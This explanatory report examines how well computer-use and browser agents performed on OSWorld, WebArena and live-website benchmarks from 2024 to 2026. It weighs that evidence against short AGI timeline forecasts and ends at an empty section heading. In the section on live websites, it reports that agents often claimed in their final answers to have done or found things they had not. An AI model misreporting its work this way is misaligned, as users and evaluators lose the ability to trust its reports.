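# Slow progress of computer-use and browser agents as an argument against short AGI timelines

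## What is a computer-use agent, and why did AGI forecasters watch it?

A computer-use agent is an AI system that completes tasks by operating a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard as a person would. The user gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as to tidy a spreadsheet, and the agent clicks and types until it reports that the job is done. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, by Sager, Meyer and colleagues, cites work from 2009 and describes an early field that concentrated on learning by trial and error. The field sped up when researchers built agents around large language models, which already have a good deal of general knowledge. ICLR Blogposts' *Computer Use Survey* gives the example of booking an airline ticket, where the agent has to find its way around the airline's site and avoid spending $10,000 on the fare.

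AI companies began releasing computer-use agents to the public in late 2024. People who forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) followed them because an AI doing office work would presumably have to operate the software that offices use. The agents' successes and failures became evidence in a dispute about how soon AI might match people at most intellectual work.

### One task, step by step

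OSWorld, a widely used test of computer-use agents, includes the instruction "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent gets this sentence and a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running inside a real one. A slide deck is already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart of PowerPoint.

The language model operates that machine only through a harness, the software that shows the model the screen, carries out its actions and limits how many steps it can take. The harness sends the model a screenshot together with the instruction, and the model replies with an action written as text. In *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the action is a line of Python code that might, for instance, click at the point 300 pixels across and 540 down, or press Ctrl and C together. The harness runs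 the line, which changes the screen, and sends the model a new screenshot.

For the slides task, a run might start with a screenshot of the deck, with a column of small slide previews down the left side. The model scrolls that column to the bottom, clicks the second-to-last preview, then clicks the last one with the Shift key held down. If the next screenshot shows both previews highlighted, the model copies and pastes with the keyboard, and one more screenshot shows whether two new slides have appeared. The model then outputs DONE, a special action that ends the attempt. (Xie and colleagues also provide WAIT, for a program that is still loading, and FAIL, for a task that the software cannot do.) If the model never ends the attempt, the harness does so at the step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their experiments. A script then checks only the final state of the machine, so an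 agent that reached the right result by an odd route gets full credit.

A person would hardly notice some of the work in that sequence. To carry out "click the last preview", for example, the agent has to work out where on the screen to click, which is called grounding. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* explains that the company had to teach its model, Claude, to count pixels accurately so that the cursor would land in the right place. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) breaks an agent's steps down further, into finding relevant information, planning, grounding, acting, taking the screenshot and reflecting on what happened. Planning and reflection each require a call to a language model, and those calls take up most of the running time.

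Sager and colleagues put the cycle into the notation of decision theory. At time $t$ the computer is in some state $s_t$, which covers every running process, but the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, such as a picture of the front window. Given the instruction $i$, it draws an action from a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t, i)$$

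This is the simplest version, and it has no memory. An agent that follows it could paste the slides, receive a screenshot much like the previous one, and paste them again. Practical agents therefore keep a record of earlier observations and actions.

The difference between the state $s_t$ and the observation $o_t$ also causes problems. Anthropic compares the model's view of the screen to a flipbook. The model gets a series of screenshots, so it misses a notification that appears and disappears between two of them.

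Newer harnesses run the cycle less rigidly. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes a setup in which the model can return a short batch of actions, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot request. The harness runs them in order and stops if one fails. The model then has to plan again based on which actions succeeded.

### Screens, pages and code

A screenshot is the most general input, since nearly every program people use displays something on a screen. Agents can also work from text, such as a web page's code. For other programs, the text is often the accessibility tree, a structured list of the buttons, fields and labels on display, like those used by screen readers for blind people. With a good accessibility tree, an agent can select a button by name instead of estimating its position. Some harnesses combine images and text by drawing numbered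 tags over a screenshot, so that the model can answer with a number.

A drawback of text input is that its quality depends on how carefully developers built the program. Sager and colleagues report that web page code tends to be orderly, while the equivalent for Windows programs is often incomplete. They suspect that agents trained on orderly text learn shortcuts that fail elsewhere, so they recommend images. Of the 87 agents in their survey, 35 used text alone, though by 2024 images had become the most common input.

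Agents also differ in how much of the computer they control. A desktop agent controls the whole machine and can copy a figure from an email into a spreadsheet. A browser agent works only inside a web browser, but it can still use shops, booking sites and much office software. Researchers have also built agents that operate phones by tapping the screen.

Other agents hardly use the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that a person sees and clicks. They write code, type commands into a terminal, or call an application programming interface (API), which lets one program instruct another directly. Such an agent could duplicate the two slides by running a short script on the file. The boundary is blurry in practice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude typically uses the screen tool together with a command line and a text editor. But any program made for people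 has a screen interface, while an API exists only where somebody has built one, which is why OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) calls the combination of screen, mouse and keyboard a "universal interface".

The *OSWorld* website separates general models, which can do much besides use a computer, from specialised models trained only for computer use. It lists a third group, "agentic frameworks", which combine several models, commonly a general one that plans and a specialised one that does the grounding.

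### Reasoning models and verifiable rewards

An ordinary language model starts on its answer at once. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) likens this to making a person write an essay as a stream of consciousness. A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In this training, the model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training process strengthens whatever produced the successful ones. After enough of it, models write out long workings in which they try an approach, check it and sometimes abandon it. OpenAI released the first well-known example, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the early gains were most striking in mathematics and programming. Computer-use agents also used this method from the start. OpenAI describes the model behind its first agent as combining image understanding with reasoning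 trained by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A verifiable reward is a score that a program can compute, for example by comparing a final answer with the known one or running code against tests. No person has to read the attempts, so a developer can score a vast number of them. Some computer tasks also have verifiable rewards. The script that checks the slide deck computes one, but people had to write that script. Xie and colleagues needed 134 different checking functions for their 369 tasks, and they also had to prepare a starting state for each task. No such script can determine whether the slides would persuade a client.

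### AGI and the drop-in remote worker

AGI has no agreed definition. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) defines it as AI that can carry out complex knowledge work at or above the human level, which suits the subject of this report. The definition concerns work, not understanding or experience, so in principle one could check whether AI meets it by looking at what AI gets done.

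People with short timelines think that AGI, or at least AI able to transform the economy, is likely within a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in the long June 2024 essay quoted above. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) highlighted his claim that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Kannegieter wrote to dispute that date.

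Aschenbrenner expected AI to enter the economy as a "drop-in remote worker", which a firm would take on much as it does an employee who works from home. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* describes the idea as millions of autonomous, "computer-savvy" agents, each given the background of a particular organisation and job. The models of 2024 were nowhere near this. Aschenbrenner wrote that they had no long-term memory, mostly did not think before answering, could manage only short exchanges, and "can't use a computer". He thought the models already had most of the raw ability and that these limits could be removed, and he predicted that by 2027 developers would have turned the chatbot into something more like a coworker.

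The item about computers seemed hard to do without. A remote employee meets the firm almost entirely through a screen: the mail, the calendar, the expenses system, perhaps a twenty-year-old stock program that nobody is going to rewrite. An AI that needed a purpose-built connection to each of these would not be "drop-in", because the firm would first have to rebuild its software around it. Anthropic gave much the same reason for training Claude to use a screen. Developers had until then made tools to fit the model, the company wrote, and now the model could fit the tools. (An agent that writes code can get around some of the clicking, so the requirement was never absolute.)

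Computer use also gave forecasters something they could observe, unlike the distance to AGI, which nobody can measure directly. Anyone can ask an agent to fill in a form a hundred times and count the failures. Reliability mattered more than an occasional impressive run, because an assistant saves little work if someone has to check every order it places. Aschenbrenner thought the missing pieces were fairly small. If so, agents should have become dependable soon after developers focused on them. If they stayed unreliable for years, that would suggest something larger was missing.

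At least one prominent short-timelines forecast expected computer-use agents to be clumsy at first. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress published in April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland titled the opening chapter "Stumbling Agents" and set it in the middle of that year. In it, companies advertise computer-using agents as personal assistants that respond to requests such as "order me a burrito on DoorDash". The forecast depended on how quickly agents would improve, so clumsy agents in 2025 did not contradict it.

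### The first products

Anthropic was the first of the leading AI companies to offer computer use, which it opened to developers as a public beta on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as experimental and "at times cumbersome and error-prone". It was more a component than a finished product. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (2024), that developers had to supply the computer and send the model its screenshots.

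OpenAI followed on 23 January 2025 with Operator, a browser agent for American subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Operator used a browser running on OpenAI's own machines, and *Introducing Operator* (2025) explains that it handed control back to the user for logins and payments. The launch came amid talk of 2025 as the year of the AI agent, but Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) noted that every task in the demonstration was already easy to do without an agent. OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT that July.

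The Chinese startup Butterfly Effect presented Manus on 5 March 2025. According to ETCentric's *Startup Claims AI Agent Manus Is an Autonomy Breakthrough*, its launch video went beyond form-filling and online shopping to chores such as preparing a report. Access required an invitation code, and China Daily reported the next day that codes were selling for nearly 100,000 yuan (about $13,800). The company had underestimated demand, and its co-founder Zhang Tao apologised. Asia Times reported that he compared Manus to a newborn baby, still far from what the company wanted to deliver.

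Sceptics of short timelines contrasted these faltering agents with reasoning models, which were improving quickly at mathematics and programming over the same months. They concluded that the new training worked mainly in narrow domains where a program can check the answer. They argued that most jobs lie outside such domains, so the improvements were weak evidence that a drop-in remote worker was near, and AGI was probably further off than the forecasts suggested.

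## How well did agents do short tasks on a screen from 2024 on?

Most of the evidence that early agents performed poorly comes from OSWorld, the benchmark that contains the slide-copying task. Xie and colleagues released it in April 2024. Nine computer science students, all co-authors of the paper, spent about 1,800 hours writing and checking its 369 tasks. They looked for ideas in official tutorials, Reddit, how-to sites, TikTok and other places where people go for help with computers. The tasks use ordinary programs such as Chrome, the Thunderbird mail program, the image editor GIMP and the office suite LibreOffice, and 101 of them need more than one program. Thirty require a feature that the program has dropped or never had, so the correct response is FAIL.

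In a fairly typical task, the user wants to clean up the computer by deleting any cookies, the small records a website leaves in the browser, that Amazon has saved. The agent can open Chrome's settings, find the page that lists stored site data, search for Amazon and delete the results. The checking script then looks for any amazon.com cookies in the browser. A fiddlier task asks the agent to rename a sheet in a spreadsheet, copy it, put the copy in front of another sheet and add "(Backup)" to the copy's name. For this task, the script compares the saved file with a correct one.

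Most of these tasks are short. Xie and colleagues had computer science students attempt every task, and the median time was 112 seconds, though a fair number took 15 minutes or longer. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks. They had basic computer skills but had never seen the tasks or the programs before, so someone who used LibreOffice every day would presumably do better.

The best model in the 2024 paper, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree without images, completed 12.24% of the tasks. Every model that worked from plain screenshots stayed below 6%. The models' results varied widely by program, while people scored between 70% and 75% in every category. GPT-4o completed 42% of the operating-system tasks, where an agent can often type commands, but no model got above 9% on office documents or above 8% on tasks that involved several programs. Office work across several programs is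 roughly what a drop-in remote worker would do all day.

Changes to the screen made an agent fail more often, even on tasks it had handled fairly well. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks that their agent completed about 51% of the time, then moved the window, shrank it or cluttered the screen with other programs. The success rate fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change.

### OSWorld scores from 2024 to 2026

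AI companies adopted OSWorld as a standard measure, so readers can follow the scores from one release to the next. Anthropic and OpenAI reported most of the scores in the table when they launched each model. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 score comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*. Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (2025) covered that launch on 29 September 2025. The GPT-5.4 score comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*. The Claude Opus 4.8 score comes from a table that R&D World compiled from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports that accompany its models.

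Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a score of 85.0%, averaged over five runs, for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the same underlying model with extra safeguards, and R&D World lists the same score for both.

The OSWorld team also runs some models itself, on a version of the test it revised in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces those results. A dash in the table means the leaderboard lists no result for that model.

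| Date | System | First reported score | OSWorld team's own run, revised test (Yutori) | Source of first score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Students new to the software | 72.4% | – | Xie and colleagues |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | 12.2% | – | Xie and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% (22.0% with more steps) | – | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | Operator's model | 38.1% | 31.3% | OpenAI |
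| **28 July 2025** | **Benchmark revised, now "OSWorld-Verified"** | | | Xie and colleagues |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 62.9% | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | – | OpenAI |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | – | R&D World |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 86.0% | Anthropic |

For the revision, the OSWorld team fixed tasks that users had reported as faulty. It asks researchers to compare new results only with others from the revised version. Researchers may leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which is why Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 361 tasks. Operator's model scored about seven points lower in the team's run than at launch, although the two runs may have differed in settings as well as tasks. The human score that OpenAI compared with GPT-5.4's still comes from the 2024 paper.

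Agents were still weak in the middle of 2025, but they were improving quickly. Operator's model was 34 points below the students when it came out. Claude Sonnet 4, the leader in May 2025 according to Anthropic, completed 42.2%, so anyone who tried an agent that summer could reasonably conclude that it was bad at using a computer. But in October 2024 the best score that Anthropic could report was 14.9%, or 22.0% with more steps. Sonnet 4.5 reached 61.4% four months after Sonnet 4, and GPT-5.4 passed the students about seventeen months after a leading company first released a computer-use agent to the public. Scores also rose steeply in the OSWorld team's own runs, which all use the revised test, from 31.3% for Operator's model to 62.9% for Sonnet 4.5, released eight months later, and 86.0% for Fable 5. As of early August 2026, the highest result on Yutori's list is 90.2%, from an agent by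 Intelligence Indeed that can write code as well as click.

Agents remained worse than experts even after passing the students. The OSWorld team measured Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 72.1%, almost exactly the human baseline. But Anthropic acknowledged in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* that the model "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans at using computers".

### How much of the gain came from the models?

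Part of the rise came from allowing agents more steps. The agents of 2024 had only 15, while most of the top results on Yutori's list come from runs of up to 100. Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps and 62.9% with 100. Comparing 12% with 85% therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved, though even with 15 steps Sonnet 4.5 scored far higher than Operator's model, which got 26.0%.

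Newer models also gained more from being allowed extra steps. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 added 8.5 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), 10.2 for Sonnet 4 and 20 for Sonnet 4.5. These are single runs, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the jump from 10.2 to 20 is large. A plausible explanation is that earlier models tended to use the extra steps to repeat themselves, while Sonnet 4.5 could more often notice a mistake and recover.

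Scores also depended on the software around a model, which sometimes kept it from doing tasks it was already capable of. OpenAI first reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex, the predecessor of GPT-5.4, and later 74.0% for the same model. The only change OpenAI mentions is a setting that let the model see screenshots at their original resolution. Anthropic retested an earlier model after fixing a fault in its zoom tool and letting its models write more on each turn, and found that the score it had reported was too low.

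The results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, are especially relevant to the sceptics' argument. Alone, o3 completed only 23.0% of the revised tasks, even with 100 steps. Researchers at Salesforce and the University of Hong Kong then paired it with Jedi, a much smaller model they had trained for grounding. With o3 deciding what to do and Jedi working out where to click, the pair completed 51.0%. Another agent built on o3 reached 56.0% in the same month. Apparently, o3's planning was quite useful on a screen, and much of its low score came from trouble with seeing and pointing. These results don't settle how widely reasoning training generalises, but they suggest that o3's 23% understates how much reasoning helped.

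### Browser agents and WebArena

Progress looks less impressive on WebArena, the best-known test for browser agents. It uses working copies of several kinds of website, including an online shop, a shop's management pages and a discussion forum. Researchers host the copies themselves, so an agent's mistakes don't affect a real business. The 812 tasks are variations on 241 templates and are quicker than OSWorld's. When Xie and colleagues gave 100 of them to their students, the students took a median of 35 seconds and got 88% right. OpenAI uses a lower human baseline, 78.2%, for the whole test.

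Operator's model scored 58.1% in January 2025, about three-quarters of the human figure. The previous best browser agent had scored 57.1%, but it relied on methods specific to the web. Earlier agents that used only a screen, mouse and keyboard had reached 36.2%. On OSWorld, Operator's model scored about half the human figure. OpenAI also reported 87% on WebVoyager, which tests agents on live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, but noted that most of its tasks are relatively simple.

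Fourteen months later GPT-5.4, with access to the pages' code as well as screenshots, scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of the test. GPT-5.2 had scored 65.4%. The two versions of the test may not be equally hard, so the nine-point difference is only a rough measure of progress, but it is much smaller than the gain on OSWorld. The result is also still below what people achieved on the original. Progress looks faster on another browser test, Online-Mind2Web, so benchmarks can be cited for either view of how quickly browser agents improved. GPT-5.4 reached 92.8% on that test from screenshots alone, against 70.9% for the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser.

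### What happened when people used them

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, so it doesn't show how reliably an agent does any particular one. When OpenAI launched Operator, it published results from a small trial on live websites, with ten attempts at each of eight prompts. Operator succeeded every time at entering a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist and at making a Spotify playlist of 1990s songs. It found a deal on a particular soda at the retailer Target nine times. But it found a Seattle townhouse that met requirements for price, size and energy efficiency only three times, and correctly formatted a few lines of text only four times, in an online editor that had seldom appeared in its training.

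Operator's success also depended on how the prompt was worded. OpenAI asked it to find a London concert hall for 150 people on a given date, below a given price, with parking and wheelchair access. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. When the prompt also stated the closing time and suggested looking in the site's filters section, it succeeded in eight of ten. OpenAI chose these prompts to illustrate strengths and weaknesses, so their average would mean little. The difference between the two results still matters, because Operator may save little effort for a user who has to know where the filters are and check the result anyway.

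Five months later the journalist Timothy B. Lee spent about a week using the agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Manus. By then OpenAI had replaced Operator's original model, based on GPT-4o, with one based on o3. OpenAI's launch video had shown Operator ordering groceries from a handwritten list of five items. In *Computer-use agents seem like a dead end*, Lee (2025) describes giving Operator a picture of his own list of 16 items.

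Operator made its first mistakes reading the shopping list. Asked for the items with a check mark, it included several without one, such as lemons and honey. It also read five bananas as fifteen and missed the Cheerios. After Lee corrected the list, Operator easily found the website of his nearest Harris Teeter supermarket and put 13 of the 16 items in the basket, leaving out the pineapple, onions and pasta sauce. A second attempt went worse. The site logged Operator out partway through, and after Lee logged it back in, it wrongly reported that some items were not available for delivery. Filling the basket took more than 30 minutes and several interventions, while Lee ordered the same 16 items himself in under four minutes. He found the other two agents worse than Operator.

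None of Lee's corrections was difficult, but he had to be there to make them. His experience shows how a few modest errors can use up all the time an agent was supposed to save, though one shopper with one list cannot provide a success rate.

More systematic timing from the same month matches his experience. In *OSWorld-Human*, Reyna Abhyankar and two colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, and the company GenseeAI worked out by hand which steps each OSWorld task requires, then compared 16 agents with that standard. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. The best completed 42.5% of tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure, which accounts for efficiency.

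The researchers also timed Agent S2, then the leading open-source agent, on 37 of the tasks. Planning and reflection took up 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the program. Creating a user account with access to a single folder took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. In another example, an agent needed 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person less than 30 seconds.

Unnecessary steps can account for only a small part of that. Twelve minutes is at least 24 times as long as a person needs, and the leading agents took at most 2.7 times the necessary steps, so most of the delay must come from the time each step takes. Abhyankar and colleagues explain that the harness sends the model the history of all previous steps every time, so the input keeps growing, and steps near the end of a task can take three times as long as those at the start. Clicks and screenshots add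 little to the delay. This slowness made the agents of 2025 close to useless for anyone sitting and waiting, but it is weak evidence about which tasks agents can do. A faster model, or a harness that sends less history, would reduce it even if the agent made the same decisions.

### Lee's argument about products

Lee concluded that none of the three agents was close to ready for real use. His title, however, is based on his prediction that agents of this kind would fail to catch on even after developers fixed the slowness and the mistakes, which he expected them to do. He thought that using a website through an agent does little to improve the user's experience, and that people would find it a confusing and clumsy way to do what they can already do directly.

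Lee's argument is about demand, and he assumed the technical problems would be solved, so it supports scepticism about short timelines less than its title suggests. Early products offer some evidence for his view of demand. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro, combining coding, reasoning, and computer use*, from March 2026, ChatGPT's earlier agent mode "worked unreliably and was rarely used". But unreliability alone could explain the low use, so this is little evidence that a reliable agent would also fail.

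Lee's argument is also strongest for a shopper at home who knows the website and has four minutes to spare. A company collecting the same information from thousands of websites does not much care whether the interface is pleasant, because nobody is watching it. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.4 quotes a customer that tested the model on about 30,000 online portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations. The model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time and always within three attempts, against roughly 73% to 79% for earlier computer-use models, and it finished about three times as fast. OpenAI selected that quotation to sell the product, and this work is far more repetitive than most office jobs. Still, an agent that fails one time in twenty can be worth using for it if the company can tell which attempts failed and run them again.

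## What do computer-use benchmark scores measure?

An OSWorld score can overstate or understate an agent's ability because it depends on the scripts that check the tasks. A script that is too strict can fail an agent that did the task, and one that is too lax can pass an agent that did it badly. An agent can also pass by writing code, with little use of the GUI. Epoch AI examined these problems in a review of OSWorld. One researcher went through every task, and a second checked a random sample.

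Epoch AI, using the step counts in *OSWorld-Human*, reports that most tasks need fewer than ten clicks, key presses or text entries, with a median of six. In one six-step task, the agent has to colour the background layer of a picture already open in GIMP green without changing the object in front. Only about 5% of tasks need more than 50 steps. One of these, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104. A typical task is a piece of some larger job, so even a perfect score wouldn't show whether an agent could do the whole job.

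### Ambiguous and faulty tasks

One OSWorld instruction begins "Align the first textbox on slide 3 to the right" and continues with the centre for slide 4 and the left for slide 5. "Align" could mean moving the box across the slide or shifting the text inside it. On two of the slides the box also belongs to a group, so "the first textbox" might mean the top box or the whole group. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the task was fair. The intended answer is to align the text within the top box, so an agent that moved the boxes would fail even if it handled LibreOffice well. The agent can't ask which meaning is intended, as a colleague probably would.

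By Epoch AI's count, about 10% of the tasks have errors serious enough to make them invalid, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. In one, the user asks to see cars for hire at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the checking script also requires a pickup time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. Other errors can help the agent. In another task, the user wants to zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big, but the script accepts any reduction, including one that leaves the sheet too small to read. About 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so they can become harder or impossible when a site changes.

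*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often agents lose credit through such faults. Two AI models and human reviewers re-examined 57 OSWorld runs that the scripts had marked as failures. In eight of them, the agent had done the task. Two more involved broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. If eight in 57 is typical of failed runs, an agent that scores 40% really completed about 48% of the tasks. The sample is small, though, and contains only failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved.

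XLANG Lab, the group behind OSWorld, has repaired many of these faults, but the repairs make scores from different versions hard to compare. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (XLANG Lab, 2025) describes about 300 fixes in the July 2025 revision. Epoch AI says the revision changed most of the instructions, while XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the scripts and edited instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI also found that XLANG Lab had changed a further 10% of instructions since that revision. XLANG Lab advises against comparing scores from before and after the July revision, but Anthropic combines them in its chart of its Sonnet models' progress, which it acknowledges in the caption.

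But the repairs can't explain most of the rise in scores, because scores also rose steeply among runs on the revised test.

### What the human baseline means

The students' 72% understates what people can do, because the students were new to the programs and some of the tasks were faulty. Epoch AI assumes that they failed because of some mixture of unclear instructions, invalid tasks and weak motivation. It also reasons that ambiguity can affect at most 28% of tasks, since the students completed the rest. This limit is rough, because a person can complete an ambiguous task by guessing correctly what the instruction means.

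The comparison was reasonably fair for the agents of 2024, since the students had the same instructions as the agents. It became less fair after July 2025, when XLANG Lab kept the old human score for the revised test. Some of the repairs would presumably have helped the students too, so the repairs could explain GPT-5.4's lead of less than three points over them. The later scores of about 85% are harder to explain that way, but a proper comparison would require people to take the revised test.

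### Browser agents on live websites

Browser agents seemed much further along in early 2025, because developers were reporting success rates near 90% on WebVoyager. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, doubted those figures and examined the benchmark. WebVoyager covers only 15 websites, and its creators used a language model to generate many of the tasks. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that could only search Google and open a result. It completed 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

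The grading was also lenient. WebVoyager's automatic grader is a language model that takes the agent's final answer into account, and agents often claimed in that answer to have done or found things they had not. With GPT-4o as the grader, its verdicts matched human verdicts only about 74% of the time.

Xue and colleagues then built a harder test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. They took many of the tasks from an older collection written by crowd workers, discarding those that no longer worked. They started each agent on the relevant site and told it not to use Google Search. At least two people graded every attempt from the screenshots and the record of actions, and a third settled disagreements.

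The agents scored far lower than their developers had reported. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. Browser Use, an open-source agent with a reported score of about 90%, completed 30.0%. That was no better than SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, which completed 30.7%. Anthropic's agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 56.3%. Both leading agents did well on easy tasks, which take a person five steps or fewer, but their success rates fell steeply on longer ones. Claude completed 90.4% of the easy tasks and Operator 83.1%.

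Xue and colleagues changed the sites, the tasks, the grading and the rules on searching all at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any one change. A later study, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026), kept WebVoyager's basic design but removed tasks that needed no real browsing, such as finding the men's 100-metre record. It also clarified vague instructions and required the agent to stay on the named site. Operator scored 68.6% overall, ranging from 100% on Apple's site to 35% on Booking.com. Most of these researchers work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent, but their figure is not far from that of Xue and colleagues.

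Grading can also make agents look worse than they are. Xue and colleagues reproduce figures from a collection of browser-agent runs graded by hand. On the collection's WebArena tasks, people judged 55.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts successful, while the official scripts passed only 30.8%. Slow progress on WebArena may partly reflect scripts marking successful attempts as failures.

### Letting users set the task

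Another way to avoid faulty scripts is to let people bring their own tasks and judge the results. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up a website for this. A user prepares a Windows or Linux desktop and writes an instruction, such as posting a CV from the desktop to a Slack channel. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical machines. The user watches both, says which was better and marks each as correct or not.

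After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes on 12 agents. The best agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, were right only 52.3% and 52.0% of the time. Operator, which had beaten Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Online-Mind2Web, was right 37.4% of the time. Users' instructions were short and often vague, but agents here could ask for clarification. Those that asked once or twice won more often than those that never asked or asked repeatedly.

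These tasks are less natural than they sound, because about three-quarters of the users were paid crowd workers, who had to submit a task to take part. There is also no human success rate for comparison. Still, the people who wrote the instructions judged whether the agent had done what they meant, which OSWorld's scripts cannot do.

### Clicks or code?

Suppose a user wants every blank cell in the range B1:E30 of a spreadsheet to take the value of the cell above it. Someone working by hand could look through the 120 cells and copy values down, or use a menu command to select all the blanks at once. An agent gets full credit whether it works through the interface in this way or writes a short Python script that opens the file and fills the blanks in each column from top to bottom.

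Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, and that in a further 30%, commands and Python scripts can replace much of the clicking. Even an agent with only a mouse and keyboard can open a terminal and type commands. Epoch AI did not measure how often agents took these shortcuts, but it did see Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for editing spreadsheets when its harness included no tool for running code.

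Some developers built agents around this shortcut. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes a system in which one model plans the work and hands each part either to a model that writes code or to one that clicks. The system led the revised OSWorld in July 2025 with about 60%, compared with 43.9% for Claude Sonnet 4. In Computer Agent Arena, CoAct-1 scored 41.8% and Sonnet 4 scored 52.0%. Sonnet 4 did better on the users' tasks than on OSWorld, so harder tasks alone can't explain CoAct-1's drop. Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often used code where clicking would have worked better. But CoAct-1 received only 110 votes, so its success rate could be off by about nine points either way.

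By 2026 an agent could do well on OSWorld without seeing the screen. In *WeaveBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on the benchmark as two different agents. One worked only through commands and code, including code that controlled the browser, and completed 79.1% of the tasks. The other used screenshots, mouse and keyboard and completed 77.3%, in about twice as many steps. An AI judge graded both agents, so their scores can be compared with each other but not with official ones. The results suggest that Epoch AI's estimates understate how much of OSWorld can be done with code, and that a score alone can't show whether an agent earned it by writing code or by using the screen.

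Other experiments from 2026 also show that agents can operate programs through the screen. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 440 tasks in 18 programs and told the screen-based ones not to use scripts or commands. GPT-5.4 completed 59.1% of the tasks through the screen. The best command-line agent completed 48.2%, but it was limited to a set of ready-made commands with many gaps, so the result doesn't show that clicking is the better method. In a comparison in *OpenComputer* (2026), the command-line agent could write its own scripts, and the screen-based agents still passed more of the 343 tasks suited to both methods.

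Neither experiment covers the agents of 2024 and early 2025. The best evidence on those agents comes from live websites, where an agent can't bypass the interface by editing a file on its own machine. Anthropic's agent completed 29.0% of Online-Mind2Web tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released four months later. People graded both models on the same tasks using the same procedure. In Computer Agent Arena, the two models were correct 35.8% and 52.3% of the time. Better coding could explain part of the gain in Computer Agent Arena, but it is unlikely to explain the gain on Online-Mind2Web.

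### Which claims about 2024 and 2025 hold up?

Agents were bad at using computers in 2024. Even with credit for every task that Epoch AI would call invalid, the best agent in the original OSWorld paper would have scored about 22% instead of 12%. The leading agents were still unreliable in the first half of 2025, when human judges found that they failed roughly four in ten tasks on live websites and about half of the tasks that users set.

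The evidence does not support the claim that browser agents had nearly mastered everyday web tasks by early 2025. Claims based on a lead of a few points are also unreliable, because changing the grader or repairing the benchmark can move a score by more than that.

Agents improved quickly, but how quickly is less certain. Claude Sonnet 4 led OSWorld when it came out in May 2025, yet users judged it correct no more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some of the OSWorld gains may have come from better coding, which would make them weaker evidence of progress outside the domains where reasoning models were already strong. A sceptic would still have to explain why success on live websites nearly doubled between two releases from the same company.

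## How far did computer use trail coding and mathematics?

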